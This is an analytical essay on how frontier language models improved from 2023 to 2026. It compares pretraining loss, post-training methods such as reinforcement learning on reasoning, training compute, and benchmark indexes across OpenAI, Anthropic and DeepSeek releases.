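Epoch AI estimated Claude 3 Opus's training compute from its benchmark scores, so the estimate is weak evidence that rivals caught up as soon as they did training runs of the same size. Under this method, any model that scores like GPT-4 will appear to have used similar compute. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, is better evidence, because Meta published the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Its largest version took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and performed at about GPT-4's level. GPT-4 doesn't seem to have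 depended on a secret that others couldn't replace with compute and their own research.

The year's lead fits poorly with Christiano's argument that someone will already have trained a slightly worse system because it would be profitable. No company is known to have released a model before March 2023 with training compute between PaLM's 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵, although one with a third of GPT-4's compute would have been very valuable. OpenAI could surely have trained such a model, but few other companies had enough chips, and until ChatGPT became popular they had much less reason to think customers would pay for it.

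## Post-training between base models, 2023 to 2025

For about two years after GPT-4, the base models behind OpenAI's main releases got only slightly better at predicting text. Their loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.902 for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Over the same period, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) rose from 126 to 147. The scores are noisy (the original GPT-4 gets 126 and its June 2023 update gets 122), but a 21-point rise is much too large to be noise. Most of the gain seems to have come from post-training and from new ways of using a finished model.

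### Equal loss, unequal scores

The best evidence came out in December 2026, when Anthropic followed OpenAI in publishing the loss of its base models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared both companies' losses with their models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. (Jared Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.) 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists these figures:

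| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

"Claude 3.6" is a nickname for an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two companies measure loss on different text, so the table doesn't show that Anthropic's base models were better. Anthropic also tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with the settings available to the public. Neither problem affects the rise within each family.

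Between GPT-4o and o3, the AECI score rose by 22 points, while the loss fell by 0.002, or about five weeks of progress at the rate Cotra and Denain fitted to those years. GPT-4.5, a larger model with a clearly lower loss, scored only 137. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

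Two models with equal loss don't necessarily share a base model. OpenAI doesn't disclose which base model each of its models was built from, but *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tries to infer this from knowledge cut-off dates and prices. Models whose training text ends at different dates probably have different bases, and models with similar prices are probably similar in size. The group's best guess is that OpenAI made o1 from GPT-4o, but made the released version of o3 from GPT-4.1, a newer and cheaper base. If so, OpenAI did complete a new training run in this period, and used it to make its models cheaper to operate rather than better at predicting text.

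### Ways to improve a finished base model

The oldest method is fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of chosen examples. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI released in early 2022, combined this with rewards for answers that people preferred. The extra training used about 0.3% as much compute as training GPT-3.

Some improvements don't change the model's parameters. A user can prompt the model to write out its intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, which lets it work through calculations that it can't do in a single pass. A developer can connect the model to a calculator or a web browser, though it may need some fine-tuning to use them well. A scaffold is a program that divides a job among copies of the model, runs the code they write and returns any errors so that they can try again. Developers can also have the model write many answers and submit the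 most common one, or the one that a second model rates highest.

Distillation trains a small model on the output of a large one. The small model costs much less to run and can perform almost as well. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, along with a smaller one, o1-mini. O1-preview has an ECI score of 135.8 and o1-mini has 136.6, so the smaller model did at least as well. AI Futures Project thinks OpenAI also used its strongest models to produce training data for the next ones, which would carry gains from one release over to the next.

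Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks made the biggest difference. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can grade, such as mathematics questions with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, writing out its reasoning. In a common version, the training program compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem, then makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so the program reinforces the two right attempts with a weight of 0.75 each and discourages the six wrong ones with a weight of 0.25 each. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

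Models trained this way, called reasoning models, learn to write long chains of thought in which they check their work and try other approaches. This makes it worthwhile to use more compute on each query. Repeated attempts also help if there is a way to recognise a correct answer. A model that succeeds on 4% of attempts will find a solution within 50 attempts about 87% of the time, using 50 times the compute.

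### Post-training gains in units of training compute

These methods help with different tasks, so it is hard to say how much they add up to. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with compute C, apply the improvement and measure the new score. Then estimate C′, the training compute that an unimproved model would need for the same score. The gain is

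compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One of their cases is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although it took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train and GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold, while learning to use the tools added only about 0.1%. Translation did not improve significantly, although one of the tools was a translator.

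Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They worked out gains from other researchers' published results, which often gave only a minimum:

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using several tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts and mathematics | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Chain of thought | over 9 on many tests | none | 10× |
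| Agent scaffold (LATS) | over 10 on programming | none | 80× |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

Most of the improvements studied were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many to more than a 20-fold increase. At the trend rate of 4.5-fold a year, a fivefold increase would take about 13 months and a 20-fold increase about two years. With the LATS scaffold, GPT-3.5 wrote better short programs than GPT-4 did with ordinary prompting, a gain of a whole model generation on that one test.

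Multiplying these gains together would be a serious mistake. Many of the techniques overlap, and a 20-fold gain in arithmetic is worth much less than 20 times the training compute, which would improve nearly everything. The figures also date from a time when models had little post-training. When Davidson and colleagues repeated their estimate for chain of thought with newer models, they found smaller gains. Other gains can't be expressed in this unit at all, because C′ has no value when a model with tools and a scaffold can do something that no bare language model can, such as plan and run a chemistry experiment.

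Epoch AI later estimated, in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on a set of hard science questions and two sets of mathematics problems. About half of the benefit seems to come from the training and half from longer reasoning when the model is used. Compute would take 18 months to grow tenfold at the trend rate, so on these tests OpenAI got about as much from one new kind of post-training as from 18 months of growth in pre-training compute. But reasoning models do especially well on these tests, and mathematics was also where Zhang and colleagues saw newer models exceed forecasts based on compute.

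The low cost matters for safety because it lets many more people improve a model. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. If fine-tuning takes between 0.01% and 1% as much compute, it costs between $5,000 and $500,000. They suggest that developers keep a safety buffer by turning on protective measures before a model becomes dangerously capable, because someone may later find a cheap way to make it so.

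### Three series of releases

The Chinese company DeepSeek is a useful third case because it publishes its models' parameters, so outsiders don't have to guess which base model each one uses. It released V3 in December 2024 and, 25 days later, R1, a reasoning model it had made from the V3 base. AI Futures Project puts post-training at about 20% of R1's total compute. These are the ECI scores for the three companies' models:

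| Model | Release date | ECI | Step | Months since previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | | |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | | |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | 134.3 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 141.8 | 7.5 | 4.1 |
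| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 133.1 | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | 28 May 2025 | 142.0 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | 145.0 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The median step is 4.4 points and the median interval is four months. OpenAI's models gained 18.3 points in total, Anthropic's 11.8 and DeepSeek's 13.4, so a typical step was between about a quarter and two-fifths of a company's total gain. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4o and o3, its customers would have seen a single jump of about 18 points.

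The smaller steps are uncertain because the 90% confidence intervals on most of these scores are 3 to 9 points wide. DeepSeek's last two steps also combined post-training with changes to the base model. The company trained the base on more text in the summer of 2025, then changed how the network attends to long documents. It had earlier improved the version of V3 that answers without reasoning first, raising its score from 133 to 137 in three months.

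The steps look even smaller when all companies' releases are placed on one timeline. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, 13 models set a new record on the index. The median gain was 2.0 points, or 7% of the total rise of 28.9 points, and the median time between records was eight weeks. None of the records came in 2023, six came in 2024 and seven came in 2025. Some of these models had new base models, so post-training alone doesn't explain the small steps. A few of the smallest gains came from "Pro" versions, which mainly use more compute on each answer.

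### The steps that remained

Developers can divide post-training into small releases more easily than pre-training. They don't have to start again from random parameters, and after each stage of RL they have a working model they can test and sell. In early 2025 each stage was also cheap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January of that year that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains (quoted by AI Futures Project). At those prices a company could afford several releases a year on one base model.

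The first use of a powerful method can still bring a large step. All three companies gained about 7 points with their first reasoning model, more than the median for the whole table. Anthropic and DeepSeek were partly catching up, since OpenAI had already shown what reasoning models could do, but OpenAI's gain was new to the field. Epoch AI's separate trend for models without reasoning training rises by a little over 6 points a year and was at 134.3 on the day o1 came out. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, which is 8.4 points above that trend, or about 16 months ahead of it.

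By the definitions used for GPT-4, o1 was an above-trend jump, and a clearer one than GPT-4. But customers got it in two parts, and the first, o1-preview, was only about six months ahead of the old trend, with a score within the range Epoch AI would have expected from that trend. The frontier then kept rising at the faster rate, so o1 may also have marked a change of slope. However, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, before any reasoning model was on sale.

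AI Impacts had argued that large jumps are unlikely unless an opportunity has only just appeared, and RL on reasoning seems to have been such an opportunity. Companies had trained powerful base models but spent very little on improving them this way. Once OpenAI had a method that worked, it could raise spending on it quickly without waiting for a new base model. Amodei expected companies to increase their RL spending from about $1 million to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Spending can't grow that fast for long, because RL would soon take as much compute as pre-training.

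Even when releases are frequent, the public can also see an advance long after it happens. OpenAI announced a model called o3 in December 2024, with very high scores. In February 2025 it said it would not release o3 separately, and in April it released a different model under the same name. AI Futures Project estimates that on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, the December version used about 100 times as much compute per task as the April one, which made it too expensive to sell. Anyone inside the company with a large enough budget could therefore use abilities that customers would not get for months, if at all.

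A new base model could bring another large step in capability if the developer can immediately apply everything it has learned about post-training. How much this adds depends on how much of that post-training the previous model had already received. Suppose the new base model uses ten times the compute of the old one, and the developer's post-training is equivalent to another tenfold increase. After post-training, the new model is 100 times ahead of the old base model in compute-equivalent terms, but only ten times ahead of the old model with the same post-training. Existing post-training methods enlarge the step only if the developer never applied them to the old model, or if they work better on the new one.

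One reason to expect the latter on hard tasks is that RL learns little from problems the model never solves. On the 30-step task used earlier, a base model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds on 0.12% of attempts. With 64 attempts at each problem, it gets at least one right answer on only 8% of the problems. At 90% per step, it succeeds on 4.2% of attempts and gets at least one right answer on 94% of the problems. A moderate improvement in the base model could therefore make a whole class of tasks trainable at once. Developers can soften this threshold by starting with easier problems or giving credit for partial solutions.

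Davidson and colleagues found some support for this in older models. Chain of thought usually helped large models more, and several other techniques worked only above a certain size. AI Futures Project was less sure that the pattern would hold for reasoning models. It suggested that RL might push models towards a ceiling set by the quality of the problems and grading, in which case a larger base model would gain less.

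The ECI scores are more consistent with equal gains. If AI Futures Project is right about which models were built from which, reasoning training turned GPT-4.1 (137.5) into o3 (147.1), and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini (135.8) into o4-mini (146.4). The gains of 9.5 and 10.6 points differ by well under the margin of error. However, the comparison is weak evidence because OpenAI may have trained the small model on a larger one's answers, which would have passed on some of the larger model's gains.

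## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: compute steps and version numbers come apart

Until 2025, each new whole-number version of OpenAI's GPT series had come from a much larger training run. In February of that year, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which used its largest pre-training run up to then but didn't become the most capable model on the market. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and it did become the most capable, even though it probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

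### The largest run up to then

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a research preview, at first only to programmers and subscribers paying $200 a month. OpenAI used more compute and data for it than for any of its earlier releases, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025), but did not publish the amount of compute or the length of the training run. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* puts the pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's, which would be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Because the model was so expensive to run, some observers guessed that it was an older design that had finished training in the summer of 2024.

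The run was hard to organise. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes a talk in which OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that no single cluster of chips was large enough. OpenAI had to divide the run among several clusters, and it couldn't reuse exactly the same software as for GPT-4. In the talk, fault tolerance, the ability to keep training when some of the hardware fails, was described as a priority for another tenfold increase.

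A tenfold increase in compute takes 18.4 months at the historical rate, but GPT-4.5 came out 23.5 months after GPT-4. On AI Impacts' measure, OpenAI's largest run was therefore about five months behind the historical trend.

### What the extra compute bought

GPT-4.5 was a better base model than GPT-4o. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists a pretraining loss of about 0.876 for GPT-4.5 and 0.904 for GPT-4o, and AECI scores of 137 and 127. If the 0.028 difference in loss applied evenly to every token, a particular correct answer 100 tokens long would be about 16 times more probable under GPT-4.5.

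At the rate Cotra and Denain fitted to those years, the drop in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 would have taken 15 months, but it took 9.5. GPT-4o had hardly improved on GPT-4, however, so part of that drop made up for earlier slow progress. The drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would have taken about 18 months at the same rate but took 23.5, which matches the result for compute.

*Pre-training isn't dead* tests the gain another way, by forecasting GPT-4.5's scores from those of Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta released eight of these models, of very different sizes, within eight months in 2024. That left little time for algorithms to improve, so the differences in their scores should come mostly from compute. The forecast extends this relationship between compute and scores to a tenfold increase in compute over GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 met or beat it. This is weaker support for scaling than it seems, because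 OpenAI had also had two years to improve its algorithms, so GPT-4.5 should have beaten a forecast based on compute alone.

The gains varied a lot between tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
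| GPQA (hard science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test and scored four times as high in mathematics, without reasoning training. It also answered far more factual questions correctly than o3-mini, as expected of a model with many more parameters for storing facts. But o3-mini, which was much smaller and cheaper, did far better in mathematics and on one of the two programming tests.

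The improvement in ordinary use was modest. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's 57% to 63% of the time, depending on the kind of question, compared with about 70% for GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's.

### Why the frontier hardly moved

The best finished model sets the frontier, and its capability depends on both its base model and its post-training. By February 2025, GPT-4.5 was competing for the top score with reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On the AECI, o1 had reached 142.5 ten weeks before GPT-4.5 came out, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 140.5 three days before. The released version of o3 followed in April with 149. Without reasoning training, the highest earlier score among the models Kaplan compared would have been Claude 3.6 Sonnet's 132.9, and GPT-4.5 would have led by about four points.

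The loss figures suggest that neither input is enough by itself. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equally good bases, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about half as fast as the best scores did overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). So roughly half of recent progress didn't require a better base. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models such as OpenAI's, but it helps explain GPT-4.5's position. OpenAI had taken a large step in pre-training but left out the methods responsible for much of the progress elsewhere.

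GPT-4.5 was also very expensive, at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for developers, or 15 and 10 times OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o. AI Futures Project guessed from the prices that GPT-4.5 was only about five times larger than GPT-4o, because larger models are disproportionately hard to run and OpenAI may have raised the price to discourage heavy use. Within two months of releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which was far cheaper and did better on most benchmarks, and announced that it would stop selling GPT-4.5 to developers.

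Opinions of GPT-4.5 differed sharply. Some users thought it wrote better and gave more thoughtful advice than any earlier model, qualities that standard benchmarks don't measure well. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) said that pre-training had begun to offer diminishing returns. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued the opposite, according to The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*. Chen seems to have been right that more pre-training still lowered the loss by a useful amount, but in early 2025 a dollar spent on reasoning training brought much larger gains. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said he believes OpenAI saw the model as a disaster because it was worse at programming than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

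### GPT-5 and its smaller run

The obvious next step was to give GPT-4.5 the reasoning training it lacked. OpenAI had written that models like GPT-4.5 would be a stronger foundation for reasoning. AI Futures Project's leading guess was that GPT-5 would be GPT-4.5, or a new base model of similar size, with a lot of post-training. The project expected OpenAI to spend about $2 billion on compute for the model, enough for 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times GPT-4's total.

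Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier whole-number generations had each increased training compute by around 100 times.

According to Epoch AI, until late 2024 developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Reasoning methods then let them cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a developer could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, about a ninth of the original total. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate that depends on the benchmark.

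This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't also use the new methods on the larger model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI ran out of time. Reinforcement learning takes many experiments, and each one needs more time and compute on a bigger model. It also takes a large supply of good problems, which people have to design and collect. Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at programming, and the public had been waiting for a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model. Lower running costs may have been another motive, though Epoch AI points out that OpenAI could have cut those by distilling a large model into a small one.

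OpenAI has never confirmed the estimate, but the loss figures it published in November 2026 fit it well. Mowshowitz reads them as showing little change in pre-training from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and puts GPT-5.5, from April 2026, at about GPT-4.5's level. Algorithms had improved since GPT-4.5, so a base model trained with the same compute in mid-2025 should have had a lower loss than GPT-4.5, not a higher one. The loss figures don't reflect reinforcement learning, so they support only the pre-training part of the estimate.

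What counts as GPT-5's training compute is also debatable. If OpenAI used a larger model to write some of the training data, part of that model's compute should arguably be included. Based on press reports of OpenAI's projected spending, Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Counting experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller.

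### GPT-5 compared with GPT-4

GPT-5 combined a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chose between them (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5*, 2025). It replaced GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT. The reasoning model did better than o3 while writing 50% to 80% fewer tokens, and OpenAI found that about 80% fewer of its answers had factual errors. These improvements are useful, but one would expect them from the next o-series model.

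Epoch AI compared the size of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with that of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. No benchmark covers both steps well, because the tests on which GPT-3 got a meaningful score had become too easy by 2025. On MMLU, for example, o3 already scored 93%. Epoch AI therefore used different benchmarks for each step, choosing ones that were prominent at the time and hard for the older model, and found dramatic percentage-point gains in both cases.

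Choosing new, hard tests for each step makes a large gain likely, since the older model starts near the bottom each time. Percentage points are also a crude unit, and Epoch AI acknowledges that going from 90% to 95% may be harder than going from 50% to 55%. Results for the original GPT-4 were missing on three tests, so Epoch AI used later versions, one of them from April 2024. These were probably better than the original, which would make GPT-5's gain look smaller.

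METR's time horizon is a better yardstick because it has no maximum and covers all three generations. GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's, compared with 36 times for GPT-4 over GPT-3. The second step also took less time. The forum thread *tdko's shortform* lists METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5 as 92 and 137 minutes, which makes it possible to compare each new generation with the model that came just before it:

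| Step | Growth in time horizon | Months needed at trend | Months that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 36× | 36 | 34 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 25× | 33 | 29 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 9× | 22 | 12 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 1.5× | 4 | 4 |

The time horizon grew about equally fast from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and GPT-5 was perhaps four months ahead of a trend in which the time horizon doubles every seven months. But on a logarithmic scale, o3 had already covered about seven-eighths of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, whereas GPT-3.5 had covered only two-fifths of the distance from GPT-3 to GPT-4. People who had used o3 in the spring got a model with a 50% longer time horizon in August, which is the increase a seven-month doubling time implies for that period.

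### Names, compute and surprise as evidence

GPT-5's name misled people who took it as a promise of another hundredfold run. One observer, in *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and concluded afterwards that GPT-5 was not a big step up from GPT-4. The time horizons suggest otherwise: it was a big step from GPT-4 and a small one from o3. If OpenAI had presented the same models as an update to GPT-4o and a successor to o3, few people would have expected a leap. (Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI originally meant GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5.)

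The size of the final training run was no better a guide. Epoch AI calculates that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 took less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs were growing fivefold a year, a rate that would compound to about 56-fold over the same period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was one of the large runs, but it didn't clearly beat the best models from other companies.

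This matters for safety because rules and company policies often use compute to decide which models need the closest attention. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* reported no significant increase in risk over existing models. It rated the model medium risk for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and low risk for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously. OpenAI's launch paper also said that GPT-4.5 was not a "frontier model", the category to which some of the company's safety commitments were limited. OpenAI later removed that sentence. In August, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as high-risk in biology and chemistry and added stronger safeguards as a precaution, though it had no definitive proof that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A regulator who looked only for OpenAI's largest training run would have focused on GPT-4.5 instead of the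 model OpenAI treated as riskier.

How much a new model surprises the public depends heavily on what people used before. Peter Wildeford's essay *GPT-5* reports that experts who tested the model in their own fields mostly found it an incremental improvement, though the essay's subtitle calls it "a giant leap for normal people". Someone moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5's reasoning model got more than a year of progress at once, including the invention of reasoning training.

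Some people pushed back their forecasts for advanced AI because of the muted reception, and a few declared the end of pre-training. That was a poor inference, since OpenAI had barely tried to scale pre-training for GPT-5, and its losses began to fall quickly a few months later.

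## The larger base models of 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly in early 2026, after hardly moving for almost three years. The public learned this on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published the company's losses back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic released its own figures twelve days later. The two curves have different shapes, which helps us judge whether 2026 brought a lasting change in slope or a delayed drop that returned OpenAI to its trend.

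### OpenAI's loss curve

Cotra and Denain count 13 models in OpenAI's data. OpenAI scored them all on one fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives rounded scores for the two oldest models, and 机器之心 gives more precise ones for several later models.

The fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about 0.08, is a convenient unit because many people remember how different those two models were. The last column of the table divides each model's total improvement over GPT-4 by that amount.

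| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Fall since GPT-4, in units of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 0.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 0.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4's | close to 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | close to GPT-4.5's | about 0.4 |
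| First model with major mathematical results | 2026 | about 0.76 | 1.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 1.9 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.2 |

The entries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 follow Mowshowitz's reading of the chart. Because OpenAI rounded the first two losses, the unit could be from 0.07 to 0.09, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.9 could be from 1.6 to 2.2. Across these ranges, OpenAI's base models improved far more in the eleven months after GPT-5.2 than in the 33 months before it.

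This doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra is 1.9 times as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-3.5. The same fall in loss can make no visible difference on one task and a large difference on another, depending on how often the old model succeeded. Suppose a task has one correct answer, 100 tokens long, and the loss falls by 0.08 on every token. The answer becomes about 3,000 times more probable (*e* to the power 8). If the old model found it once in ten million attempts, the new one finds it about once in 3,400, so anyone who tries a few times will see both models fail. If the old model found it once in 10,000 attempts, the new one succeeds 30% of the time.

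The comparison also depends on how much of the loss is unavoidable. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 0.6 of the loss on OpenAI's code is unavoidable. GPT-4 would then have removed about a fifth of the avoidable loss that GPT-3.5 had left, and GPT-6.2 Astra almost half of what GPT-4 had left. On this view, the same fall in loss is more impressive when the loss is already low.

A third complication is that the test text is all code. Raschka expects some future gains in pre-training to come from unglamorous choices such as how much code to include in the data. Adding code would probably lower the model's loss on OpenAI's codebase without making the model better at law or biology.

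### METR's fit and the missing break in capability

Cotra and Denain's two straight lines meet in February 2026. A fall as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 takes more than three and a half years at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, but about six months at the later rate of 0.156.

The second line covers only nine months, so its slope is uncertain. METR first estimated that the fall was about seven times faster than before. It now estimates four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The fit does not include the unreleased model.

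Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break at the same time, although one would expect finished models to improve faster too if base models suddenly improved this much faster. Techkoll describes a possible explanation that three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, published on 5 December. They suggest that benchmark results depend on both how good the base model is and how well the finished model uses the tokens it writes while working on a problem. On both indexes, models can write as much as they need, so a better base model or better use of tokens raises the score.

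From late 2024, OpenAI's reasoning models got much better at using output tokens, while the loss stayed nearly flat. In 2026 the loss began to fall quickly. If models' use of output tokens improved more slowly after that, the two changes could have roughly cancelled out and kept the indexes rising at a steady rate.

The hypothesis is easy to test in principle. If it is right, models that answer immediately, without written reasoning, should show a break in early 2026. 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) reports an OpenAI study from 10 November which found that models get better at complex reasoning without a written chain of thought as their pretraining loss falls. This gives some support to the idea that the base model contributes separately, but it doesn't show that its contribution jumped in February.

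None of this explains why the loss fell faster. One possible reason is that AI helped with the research. In a separate assessment of Anthropic's models, METR thought AI-assisted research was probably an important reason for their faster progress, though it could not rule out other causes. 虎嗅网 reports similar accounts of GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI staff. One researcher said a key insight for its pre-training came from discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and another said an idea for an algorithm began to work only after Codex suggested changes.

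The dates make AI assistance a poor explanation for the start of the acceleration. Mowshowitz sees pre-training improving again from GPT-5.3, and Epoch AI lists GPT-5.3 Codex as released on 5 February 2026, so OpenAI must have done most of the work on its base model in 2025. Even in March 2026, OpenAI's agents could complete on their own only 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they could complete 46%, so AI assistance may well have helped to keep the loss falling through the autumn.

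### Spud and the release of a backlog

A writer called gw on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, offers a rival account in which OpenAI's pre-training had stalled and the company eventually fixed it. A new base model, internally named Spud, then gave customers the benefit of about two years of accumulated research and computing power. In this account, the overhang consisted of better algorithms and more chips that OpenAI had not managed to put into a base model.

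The dates fit this story fairly well. In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI was working to fix problems in a new pre-training method called Shallotpeat, refining it into a model called Garlic, and using the lessons for a bigger model after that. GPT-5.2 came out the same month, followed by GPT-5.3 in February, GPT-5.4 in March, and GPT-5.5 in April. A natural guess is that GPT-5.2 used the troubled method, the next two models used the repaired version, and GPT-5.5 was the bigger model.

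GPT-5.5 is the release most clearly built on Spud, since Brockman described it as a new base, and GPT-5.5 Pro appears to be the same model with more compute per answer. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 came out too early to use Spud. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is about 0.115 lower than GPT-5.5's, so OpenAI must have trained another base model or trained Spud much further. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and its base is uncertain because OpenAI doesn't disclose which base its models use.

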